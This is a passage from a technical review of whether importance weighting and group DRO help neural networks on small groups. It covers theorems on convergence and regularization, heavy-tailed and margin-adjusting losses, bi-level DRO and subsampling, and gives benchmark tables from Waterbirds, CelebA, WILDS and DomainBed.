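with $n$ unknown numbers $a_i$. Fitting the data exactly imposes $n$ equations, one per example. If no input is a combination of the others, these equations have exactly one solution. Infinitely many parameter vectors fit the data, but gradient descent from a given starting point can reach only one of them. Any reweighting method that brings the training loss to zero must end there.

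A second theorem shows that the loss goes to zero if the step size is small and each weight settles at some positive value. It is plausible that the weights settle in group DRO, because they barely move once the losses are near zero. Zhai and colleagues trained a 784-parameter linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The group weights settled, and ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters.

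Extremely wide neural networks are nearly linear in their parameters because each parameter moves very little during training. Such a network acts like a linear model whose inputs are fixed features, namely the gradients of its output at the starting point. For a fully connected network of width $d$, Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions of reweighted and ordinary training on any new input of length at most one differ by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $d^{-1/4}$.

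With the logistic loss there is no finite solution, since larger parameters always reduce the loss further, so reweighting and ordinary training have to be compared by the direction of their parameters. Zhai and colleagues prove that if every example's weight stays above some positive value, the loss of a linear model goes to zero, and its parameters converge in direction, then that direction must be that of the max-margin classifier. The direction does converge if the example weights converge.

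Their experiment with this loss shows how far training can remain from the limit. After 10 million epochs on the same six images, the direction found by importance weighting or group DRO still differed from that of ordinary training by about 0.06, with each direction scaled to length one. The difference stopped shrinking because the loss had become too small for the computer to represent, which made the gradient zero.

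### How much regularization it takes

An $\ell_2$ penalty makes the solution depend on the weights given to the training examples. Zhai and colleagues study how strong the penalty must be for this dependence to be noticeable. They use the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \theta^{(0)}\|^2$, which pulls the parameters toward their starting values. They prove that if the average training loss still ends up below $\epsilon$, a very wide network's predictions are within order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of those from ordinary training without a penalty.

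For a linear model, one can see where the square root comes from. The loss is half the squared error, so an average loss below $\epsilon$ means that the squared training errors add up to less than $2n\epsilon$. The penalty does not take the parameters outside the set that gradient descent can reach, and within that set the training errors determine the parameters. For a new input of length at most one, this gives

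$$|f_{\text{reg}}(x) - f_{\text{ERM}}(x)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2n\epsilon}}{s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of training inputs. It is small when one input is nearly a combination of others.

An example with two training inputs makes the effect concrete. Let them be at right angles to each other and have length one, let both targets be 1, and let the parameters start at zero. The first example has a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. The prediction for each example is then a single parameter $\theta_i$, and training minimizes

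$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} q_i(\theta_i - 1)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} \theta_i^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q_i(\theta_i - 1) + \mu\theta_i = 0$, so $\theta_i = q_i/(q_i + \mu)$. Early stopping has no penalty, so with very small steps $\theta_i$ grows at the rate $q_i(1 - \theta_i)$, which gives $\theta_i = 1 - e^{-q_i t}$ at time $t$. The last column of the table shows the prediction for both examples when each has a weight of 0.5.

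| Training | Example with weight 0.9 | Example with weight 0.1 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, μ = 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Penalty, μ = 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| Stopped at t = 2 | 0.835 | 0.181 | 0.632 |
| Stopped at t = 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A ninefold difference in weight changes the predictions by less than 0.01 under the light penalty, but under the heavy penalty the two predictions are 0.4 apart. Early stopping has a similar effect. The weights change the predictions greatly at $t = 2$, but by $t = 100$ they make no difference to three decimals. The weights matter only where the fit is imperfect. Under the heavy penalty, the favored example gains 0.067 compared with equal weights, while the other loses 0.333.

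The average training loss is about 0.000025 with the light penalty and 0.065 with the heavy one. The bound gives 0.01 and 0.51, which are exactly the parameters' distances from the perfect fit.

Whether a penalty is heavy depends on the scale of the inputs. If the inputs were ten times as long, the same $\mu$ would have a hundredth of the effect on the predictions. In the experiment with six digits, $\mu = 10$ was strong enough to separate the three methods, but $\mu = 0.1$ was not.

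Zhai and colleagues conclude that unless regularization significantly lowers training performance, reweighting will give nearly the same model as ordinary training. For small groups, this conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the bound grows with the size of the training set. Suppose a model trained on Waterbirds with targets of $+1$ and $-1$ predicts 0 for all 56 waterbirds on land and fits every other example exactly. Its average loss is only 0.006, although it has learned nothing about the smallest group.

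Even at an average loss of 0.0001, $\sqrt{2n\epsilon}$ is about 0.98 for a dataset of this size, and $s_{\min}$ cannot exceed one when the inputs have length at most one. So the bound allows two models to differ by about one unit, which is half the distance between the two targets. It guarantees close agreement only when the loss is much smaller than 0.0001.

The heavy weight decay that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds lowered group DRO's training accuracy by only about one point. Average training accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether weight decay is strong enough for reweighting to matter.

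The corresponding theorem for the logistic loss gives an even weaker guarantee. It shows that a wide, regularized network assigns the same label as a max-margin classifier, but only for new inputs whose max-margin score is larger than a constant times $1/\sqrt{-\log 2\epsilon}$. That factor is 0.51 when the training loss $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and 0.24 when the loss is a million times smaller. At any loss that a real training run is likely to reach, the guarantee doesn't cover inputs near the boundary, where a shift in the boundary matters most.

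### Where the theorems stop

Zhai and colleagues name two main limits on their results, which require a linear model or a sufficiently wide fully connected network, and very long training. Critics call the behavior of such wide networks "lazy training" because the networks' features barely change during training. Networks used in practice do learn features, and group weights might influence which ones they learn, but the theorems don't account for that effect.

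The penalty in the theorems also differs from ordinary weight decay in that it pulls parameters toward their starting values rather than toward zero. The difference could be large for a pretrained network, whose starting values encode most of what it has learned.

Results on perfectly fitted networks are mixed. Under standard settings, group DRO only matched ordinary training on CelebA, as expected if both had reached nearly the same solution, but it did clearly better on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds gap may exist because training ended too early for the two methods to converge to the same solution, or because the network is too far from the lazy regime. Batch normalization may also contribute, since ResNet50 uses it and Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights still had an effect with it. But the CelebA network used it too, so it cannot fully explain the difference between the datasets.

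The theorems also do not imply that the shared solution is bad. It depends on the training examples and the starting point, so Zhai and colleagues suggest pretraining on large datasets or adding training examples. For classification, they also suggest loss functions with heavier tails, under which the weights still affect the solution in the limit.

### Early stopping on realistic benchmarks

If reweighting affects the model early in training but its effect fades later, one remedy is to stop early. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping lets reweighting methods beat ordinary training on some easy tasks, but they argue from two large benchmarks that the improvement is not significant in real applications.

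*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. Koh and Sagawa, who had introduced the group DRO algorithm, helped create it. The experiments used a separate validation set, with a shift similar to the test set's, to decide when to stop training. Higher scores are better, but each dataset has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

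| Dataset | Task | Groups in the test | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Same identities as in training | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Land use from satellite images | Same regions, later years | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Amazon | Star ratings of reviews | New reviewers | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellite images | New countries | 0.45 | 0.39 |
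| Py150 | Code completion | New code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| iWildCam | Animal species | New camera locations | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumors in tissue images | New hospitals | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatments of cells | New experimental batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Properties of molecules | New molecular structures | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in field images | New countries | 51.2 | 47.9 |

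Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on nine of the ten datasets, though on Amazon and Camelyon17 the difference is within the variation between runs. It did better on CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy was 14 points higher. The task in CivilComments is to recognize toxic comments, and the groups are defined by whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as Muslim or female.

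CivilComments is also the only one of the ten datasets that poses exactly the problem group DRO was designed for. A hospital or country missing from the training data is not a mixture of the training groups, so doing well on the worst training hospital may not help with a new one. Two other methods also beat ordinary training on CivilComments, scoring 65.6 and 66.3, and *WILDS* attributes those gains to sampling the minority group more often. So reweighting with early stopping worked on the one dataset that matches the setting of Zhai and colleagues' claim.

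FMoW is better evidence that reweighting doesn't help. All its test regions appear in the training data, with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, and group DRO still did not improve performance on the worst region. But the test images also come from later years than the training images, so this is only partly a test of performance on small groups.

The other benchmark is DomainBed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares nine methods on seven image datasets, using 45,900 trained networks. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and each network was tested on a domain excluded from its training data. The table shows average accuracy under three rules for choosing among training runs.

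| Rule for choosing a model | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data from the training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 |
| Accuracy on each training domain when left out in turn | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| Accuracy on data from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 |

Most of the difference comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where group DRO was 7 to 8 points worse. Without it, group DRO would be about half a point behind under the first rule and about half a point ahead under the third. The third rule also excludes early stopping, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained every network for the same number of steps and considered only the final version. Every test domain is new, so the benchmark provides little evidence about small groups that are present in the training data. For this subject, it shows most clearly that carefully tuned ordinary training is hard to beat, so comparisons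 with an untuned version can mislead.

Later work has restated the theory with more confidence than the practical claim. In *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, Kimura and Hino (2024) present the findings of Byrd and Lipton and of Xu and colleagues as the main results on importance weighting in deep networks, and add that its behavior in large language models is not yet understood.

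Zhai's doctoral dissertation, *Contextures* (2025), restates the theorems but describes the practical record of reweighting and distributionally robust optimization as "mixed". It says these methods can work with early stopping or with much stronger regularization than ordinary training needs. It still cites DomainBed for the negative results, although the chapter is explicitly about shifts among groups present in the training data.

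In 2026, Delzer and Bender reported gains for group DRO with heavy weight decay. These gains fit the theorems better than they fit the practical claim, but without a comparison with ordinary training under the same weight decay, they do not resolve the challenge from DomainBed.

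## The case that the loss function is at fault, not the perfect fit

The convergence results for classifiers assume the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) argue that importance weights lose their effect because of this choice of loss, and that with a different loss a model can fit every training example and still be affected by the weights. If so, strong regularization is not the only way to make group weights matter.

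### Why a heavier tail preserves the weights

The weakness of the usual loss is easiest to see with whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as putting three copies of it in the training set. Long training on the logistic loss leads to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary depends only on where the nearest examples are, so adding copies doesn't move it.

The logistic loss has an exponential tail: once the margin is large, each extra unit of margin divides the loss by about 2.7. Wang and colleagues replace this tail with a power of the margin. For a margin $z$, their *polynomially tailed loss* is

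$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(z) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\text{left}}(z) & \text{if } z < \beta \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{[z-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } z \ge \beta. \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how fast the tail falls, $\beta$ is the point where it begins, and $\ell_{\text{left}}$ is any loss that keeps the whole curve convex, differentiable and decreasing. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the loss is $1/z$ for margins above 1. At a margin of 10 it is 0.1, while the logistic loss is about 0.00005.

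In the earlier example, training point A was at a distance of 1.0 from the boundary, and B was at 1.1 with a weight of 256. B dominated the logistic loss when the parameter vector had length 10, but A dominated at length 100. Under the loss $1/z$, B contributes 256/1.1, or about 233, times as much as A at any length, because doubling the length halves the loss on every example.

For a linear classifier on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small steps converges to the direction

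$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{(y_i\, x_i^\top \theta)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{with every margin positive.}$$

The weights $w_i$ are still in the formula, and examples with larger weights tend to get larger margins. The limit does not depend on the starting point, $\beta$ or $\ell_{\text{left}}$.

With two inputs of length one at right angles, the ratio of the two margins at the minimum is $(w_1/w_2)^{1/(\alpha+2)}$. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with $\alpha = 1$ give a ratio of about 2.1, the cube root of 9, whereas the max-margin classifier would give both examples the same margin. The weights therefore still affect the margins, though the margin ratio is much smaller than the 9-to-1 ratio of the weights.

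Zhai and colleagues note that this result also holds for weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. A heavier tail doesn't help with the squared loss, where the weights have no effect on the solution for a different reason. It also doesn't fully solve group DRO's problem of stalled weights, because the polynomially tailed loss still approaches zero as the margins grow. The updates to the group weights therefore still slow down, but much later.

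### What the weights do to test error

Wang and colleagues then compare test errors in a simple case with two classes and no spurious feature. The examples of each class form a cloud around a center. The two centers lie in perpendicular directions from the origin, each at a distance $\|\mu\|$, and the number of dimensions $d$ is much larger than the number of training examples $n$. One class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, but the test set has equal numbers of both.

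If the minority weight is between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$, then with high probability the loss with $\alpha = 1$ leads to a classifier with

$$\text{test error} \le \exp\left(-c\,\frac{n}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\|\mu\|^4}{d}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 once $\tau$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{n}\,\|\mu\|^2/\sqrt{d}$. Both results can apply at once. If $n$ grows as $d^{0.2}$, $\tau$ as $d^{0.15}$ and $\|\mu\|^2$ as $d^{0.525}$, the first error vanishes as $d$ increases, while the second stays at 1/8 or more. The proof gets the 1/8 entirely from the minority class, which is half of the test set, so the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least a quarter of new minority examples.

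Balancing the two classes takes a weight of $\tau^3$ on each minority example, rather than the usual importance weight of $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of majority examples for each minority one. The cube comes from the cube root in the example with two inputs. In very high dimensions, any two training examples are nearly at right angles, so a minority example with weight $w$ contributes about $w^{1/3}$ times as much to the classifier as a majority example. The classes therefore balance when $w^{1/3} = \tau$. At an imbalance of 10 to 1, the weight is 1,000.

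In this setting, adjusting a model's scores after training can work as well as changing the loss. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, study similar clouds of data and approximate the test error of several methods. They find that, when all classes are equally easy to recognize, training with ordinary cross-entropy and then shifting each class's score by the right constant does at least as well as the best version of a loss that enforces larger margins for rare classes. Such shifts are less useful against spurious features. Making "waterbird" a more likely answer helps with waterbirds on land, but it hurts landbirds on water, which are also a minority group.

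### Experiments at a perfect fit and before it

Wang and colleagues tested their loss on neural networks with two small image datasets. The first was for Byrd and Lipton's task of telling cats from dogs, this time with 5,000 cats and 500 dogs, 80% of them used for training. The second was 2% of CelebA, with groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 photographs. Both test sets had equal numbers of images from every class or group, so the average accuracies below weight each class or group equally.

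They used no weight decay and kept training after reaching 100% training accuracy, then repeated the comparison with early stopping. "Raised" weights are the usual importance weights raised to the power of 2 on CelebA and 1.5 on cats and dogs. The figures are test accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.9 points.

| Training | Weights | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial tail | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial tail |
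|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a perfect fit | None | 79.6 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| To a perfect fit | Usual | 79.3 | 80.7 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| To a perfect fit | Raised | 78.7 | 82.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 |
| Stopped early | Usual | 84.9 | 84.0 | 62.5 | 63.4 |
| Stopped early | Raised | 85.1 | 85.9 | 61.2 | 63.5 |

At a perfect fit, weighting raised accuracy with the polynomially tailed loss by up to 4.2 points on CelebA and 6.6 on cats and dogs, but it did not help with cross-entropy. This is good evidence that a perfect fit does not by itself make weighting ineffective. The practical gain is smaller, because without weighting the polynomially tailed loss did worse than cross-entropy. Its best result at a perfect fit beat unweighted cross-entropy by 3.1 points on CelebA and 2.5 on cats and dogs.

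Early stopping improved results with both losses, and on CelebA it mattered more than the choice of loss. Cross-entropy with the usual weights and early stopping reached 84.9%, against 82.7% for the best network trained to a perfect fit. Early stopping also added about 3 points to the polynomial-tailed loss. The only exception was cats and dogs with raised weights, where it made almost no difference to that loss (63.0% and 63.5%). So a heavier tail can make weights work without regularization, but on CelebA it was a poor substitute for regularization.

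Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, suggest why early stopping helps whatever solution training would eventually converge to. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without loss re-weighting, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only by step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

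In a simplified model of the network, they show that ordinary training learns the distinctions among common classes about $\sqrt{R}$ times faster than those among rare ones, where $R$ is the ratio of class sizes. Weighting each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its size makes the speeds roughly equal, although training ends at the same fit with or without the weights. Because the simplified model replaces the inputs with vectors that training can adjust freely, it can describe the order in which a network fits its training data, but not its errors on new data.

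### Changing the margins directly

Another approach keeps the exponential tail and changes the *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) propose the *vector-scaling loss*. With two classes and margin $z$, the loss on an example from group $g$ is

$$\ell(z) = \omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_g}\, e^{-\Delta_g z}\right).$$

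It has three settings for each group: an ordinary weight $\omega_g$, an additive change $\iota_g$ and a multiplicative change $\Delta_g$. For large margins the loss is close to $e^{-(\Delta_g z - \iota_g - \log \omega_g)}$. As the parameters grow, $\Delta_g z$ grows with them, while $\iota_g$ and $\log \omega_g$ stay fixed and become negligible. Kini and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier on separable data, the solution approaches the direction of

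$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge \frac{1}{\Delta_{g_i}} \ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is the max-margin problem with a different required margin for each group. A smaller $\Delta_g$ means a larger required margin. For Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set $\Delta_g$ to the ratio of the group's size to the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3. This gives waterbirds on land a $\Delta_g$ of about 0.29, so their required margin is about 3.5 times that of landbirds on land, the largest group.

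Multiplicative changes have a drawback early in training. While all outputs are near zero, $\Delta_g$ acts like an ordinary weight, so a value of 0.29 cuts the minority group's influence to 29% of its usual level. The additive change can offset this, so the loss includes both. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent after 300 epochs, averaged over ten runs.

| Change to the logits | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
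|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Additive | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Multiplicative | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| Both | 76.7 | 78.9 |

As the theorem predicts, the multiplicative change helped more than the additive one. The best result, 79.9%, is still below the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO with strong weight decay, though Kini and colleagues did not tune their settings. On the 2% sample of CelebA, Wang and colleagues tuned every method and trained to a perfect fit. Without group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 43.1% with cross-entropy, 51.3% with vector scaling and 53.3% with the polynomial tail. With group DRO, these figures rose to 60.4%, 58.2% and 66.5%, respectively.

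Other results contradict the theorem. On cats and dogs, additive changes alone reached 66.9%, nearly as much as a tuned polynomial tail (67.3%), while multiplicative changes alone reached 60.2%, no better than plain cross-entropy. Kini and colleagues also got better results from additive changes (78.2%) than from multiplicative ones (73.3%) on CIFAR-10 with half the classes cut to a hundredth of their size. This is probably because real training ends long before the limit described in the theorem, even when training accuracy has reached 100%.

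Tuning also matters a lot. On cats and dogs, the vector-scaling loss reached 58.6% when Wang and colleagues searched around the published settings, and 69.3% when they widened the search. Byrd and Lipton complained that there was no principled way to choose the strength of a penalty, but these losses replace that choice with others just as hard.

The theory extends beyond linear models. In *Importance Tempering*, Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for networks in which scaling all the parameters by some factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. If the training loss gets low enough, the direction of the parameters approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a max-margin problem with a different required margin for each group. This direction may not be the best solution, since the problem isn't convex.

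Lu and colleagues' experiments also show a difficulty with groups that are not classes. With several classes, one can scale either the class scores or the network's internal features for each training example. On CIFAR-10 with a 100-to-1 imbalance, scaling the class scores raised worst-class accuracy from 21.5% to 57.2%, but scaling the features raised it only to 25.9%. They note that only the features can be scaled when groups cut across classes, as in Waterbirds.

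### Tests on larger pretrained models

Mor and Carmon constructed cases with three or more classes where scaling the class scores leads to a worst-class error close to one half or higher, while a loss that adjusts margins directly has almost no error on any class. When they fine-tuned a CLIP model on imbalanced subsets of CIFAR-10, scaling the scores worked about as well as adjusting the margins, but it was more sensitive to tuning and did not reach zero training error.

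*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares six losses on large models pretrained on data from individual cells. A class-balanced loss, which gives rare classes more weight, had the largest combined gain over cross-entropy, with 3.1 points more precision and 5.4 points more recall on rare classes. Additive logit adjustment raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest rare-class precision of the six. Ordinary weights can evidently still be useful in large pretrained models. But both studies are about rare classes, so they are only indirect evidence about spurious features.

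### Letting held-out data set the weights

Changing the loss leaves another problem with group DRO untouched. The algorithm chooses its group weights from training losses, which don't include the generalization gap. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* (Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro, 2024) addresses this with *bi-level group DRO*. It treats training as a game between a learner, which fits the model, and an adversary, which sets the group weights, and it gives them separate data. Each round has three steps:

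1. Measure the model's error rate on each group in the adversary's data.
2. Set each group's weight in proportion to $\exp(\eta \times \text{the sum of its error rates so far})$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Train the model for one epoch on the learner's data with those weights.

A network that has memorized its 56 waterbirds on land will still make mistakes on the adversary's waterbirds on land, so the group's weight keeps rising. Martinez Gil and colleagues also offer a *tempered loss* for the learner, which divides the margin by the group's weight when the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin. In the linear case, the required margins end up proportional to the group weights. Examples that the model gets wrong keep their original margin, which avoids the early harm that multiplicative changes can do.

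They tested the method with weak weight decay (0.0001) and no early stopping. The table shows their error rates converted to worst-group accuracy in percent. HAM10K contains skin-lesion photographs, and Adult contains tabular census data. On CIFAR-10 and HAM10K, the groups are the classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CIFAR-10 | Adult | HAM10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.2 | 71.0 | 55.9 | 83.9 |
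| Group DRO, cross-entropy | 66.8 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 91.0 |
| Group DRO, polynomial tail | 63.7 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 91.3 |
| Group DRO, vector scaling | 60.1 | 74.8 | 60.6 | 77.0 |
| Bi-level, cross-entropy | 83.5 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 92.7 |
| Bi-level, polynomial tail | 84.8 | 77.3 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| Bi-level, vector scaling | 89.7 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 83.0 |
| Bi-level, tempered loss | 89.9 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 92.9 |

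These results fit poorly with the view that the loss function is mainly at fault. On Waterbirds, changing the loss without separating the data made group DRO worse, while separating the data and keeping cross-entropy raised worst-group accuracy by 16.7 points. The tempered loss added another 6.4 points there but made little difference on the other three datasets. Results on a fifth dataset, of about 1,000 credit records, varied too much between splits to be informative.

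If exponential tails cancel any weights, bi-level training with cross-entropy should not work as well as it does. It may work because its weights keep changing. The effect of a fixed weight depends on the weight's logarithm, and growing margins eventually make that effect negligible. But if a group's held-out error stays higher than the other groups', the logarithm of its relative weight grows with every round. The convergence theorems assume that this does not happen.

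The size of the benefit also depends on the baseline. On Waterbirds, with light or no regularization, group DRO beat ordinary training by 16.9 points in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 7.1 in Kini and colleagues' and 0.6 in Martinez Gil and colleagues'.

Giving the adversary separate data requires a held-out set with group labels and enough minority examples. If the adversary could draw a new set every round, the guarantee that Martinez Gil and colleagues prove would bound the difference between held-out and true worst-case error by $\sqrt{\log(|G|/\delta)/(2\bar n)}$, where $|G|$ is the number of groups, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails and $\bar n$ is the size of the smallest held-out group. For four groups and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 13 percentage points with the 133 waterbirds on land in the standard validation set, and about 40 with the 14 or so that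 a random split would contain.

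## The case for changing the data or the final layer instead

Bi-level group DRO needs a held-out set with group labels, but that set can be used more simply. One can train a network in the ordinary way and then refit only its final layer on a balanced part of the held-out data. If the training data has group labels, one can also subsample the larger groups. Supporters say these methods perform nearly as well as group DRO without heavy weight decay or carefully timed stopping. If so, reweighting requires strong regularization, but small groups can be protected without it.

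### Why deleting examples can work where weighting them fails

Long training on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier regardless of how the examples are weighted. This classifier depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, called *support vectors*. An example can still be a support vector when its weight is tiny, but not when it has been deleted. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that, without regularization, subsampling can change a perfectly fitted linear classifier but reweighting cannot.

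Suppose every input has three parts. The core feature has length 1 and always agrees with the label. The spurious feature has length 5 and agrees with the label in 90 of 100 training examples. The third part has length 10 and is private to each example, like the accidental details of a photograph, so a classifier can use it to memorize that example but not to recognize new ones. With weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ on the two shared features and $a_i$ on the private part of example $i$, the max-margin problem is

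$$\min\ w_c^2 + w_s^2 + \sum_i a_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_c \pm 5w_s + 10a_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i,$$

with a plus sign for the 90 majority examples and a minus sign for the other 10. The solution has $w_c \approx 0.28$ and $w_s \approx 0.11$. A new majority example gets a score of 0.28 + 0.56, or about 0.83. A new minority example gets 0.28 − 0.56 = −0.28, which is the wrong side of the boundary. Positive weights would not change this solution.

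If we now delete 80 of the majority examples, the spurious feature is wrong as often as it is right, so $w_s$ is zero and new examples from both groups get a score of 0.17. Both groups are classified correctly, but the majority's score is much lower than before, and with noisier features a low score would mean more mistakes.

Stopping early also works in this example. If training starts from zero and the two groups have equal total weight, their spurious features cancel in the first gradient step. A classifier stopped after that step uses only the core feature for new inputs.

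Idrissi and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with 1,200 noise features. With ordinary training, the classifier relied on the spurious feature and used the noise to memorize the minority examples. Subsampling made the classifier rely on the core feature. Reweighting did too, but its worst-group accuracy fell as training continued.

Subsampling has this advantage only because data are finite. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that, with unlimited data, subsampling has the same best solution as weighting each group by the inverse of its share, since the weights cancel the shares. Wrong group labels hurt both methods. Suppose two minority groups each make up 2% of the data and 5% of the attribute labels are wrong. Among the examples labeled as minority, mislabeled majority examples then outnumber true minority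 examples, and by the paper's formula each minority group makes up about 11% of the subsampled data instead of 25%.

### Seven methods with equal tuning

Idrissi and colleagues tested subsampling on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of settings, including learning rate, batch size and a weight decay between 0.0001 and 1, and ran each combination five times. Training lasted 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the two text datasets. They kept the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

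The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. Reweighting here means sampling examples so that every class, or every group, appears equally often. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method, trains a network briefly and then trains a second one on data that repeats many times the examples the first one misclassified.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
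| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead over group subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and both group reweighting and group DRO average 81.3%, which is a tie given standard deviations of one to three points. Subsampling trains on only 224 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 images in CelebA. Its epochs took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO.

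On MultiNLI, group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because negation words are too rare in that dataset for a classifier to do well without learning other features. Balancing the groups removes the correlation completely, but doing so by subsampling discards about 96% of the training pairs. Group DRO can use a group's losses to limit how much weight it shifts toward that group. The explanation is a conjecture, but Sagawa and colleagues had also found that equal sampling did badly on this dataset and group DRO did well.

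### What happens without regularization

The tuned results don't show how much each method depends on regularization, so Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection using only runs with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping. In a separate test, they allowed every setting but selected runs by average validation accuracy, as someone without group labels would have to. The table shows the resulting mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets.

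| Method | Full tuning | Weak regularization only | Selection without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 64.1 | 57.9 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 | 65.6 |

Without regularization, group reweighting lost 12 points and group DRO lost 10.3, while subsampling lost only 1.5. The argument about support vectors predicts this pattern, which is the best evidence that strong regularization is avoidable.

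The same figures give less support to the claim that group DRO has no advantage without strong regularization. Ordinary training also lost 9.4 points, so group DRO's lead over it shrank only from 7.0 points to 6.1, while group reweighting's lead fell from 4.9 to 2.3. MultiNLI may account for much of group DRO's remaining lead, but the means don't show whether it does. They also don't separate the effect of weight decay from that of early stopping, because the restriction removed both.

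The test was probably easier for subsampling than it looks, because an epoch is much shorter on the subsampled data. Over 60 epochs on CelebA, subsampling trains the network on each photograph of a blond man 60 times. If an epoch of group reweighting has as many draws as there are training photographs, it uses each one about 29 times per epoch, or roughly 1,760 times in all. The reweighted network therefore had far more opportunity to memorize the smallest group. Deleting majority examples and repeating minority examples less often may both contribute to subsampling's stability.

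The winning settings differed a good deal between datasets. Each cell below gives the weight decay and the stopping epoch, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group reweighting | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.001, epoch 257 | 1, epoch 3 | 0.01, epoch 175 | 1, epoch 6 |
| CelebA | 0.1, epoch 40 | 0.1, epoch 6 | 0.1, epoch 8 | 0.0001, epoch 15 |
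| MultiNLI | 0.0001, epoch 5 | 0.001, epoch 2 | 0.001, epoch 6 | 0.001, epoch 5 |
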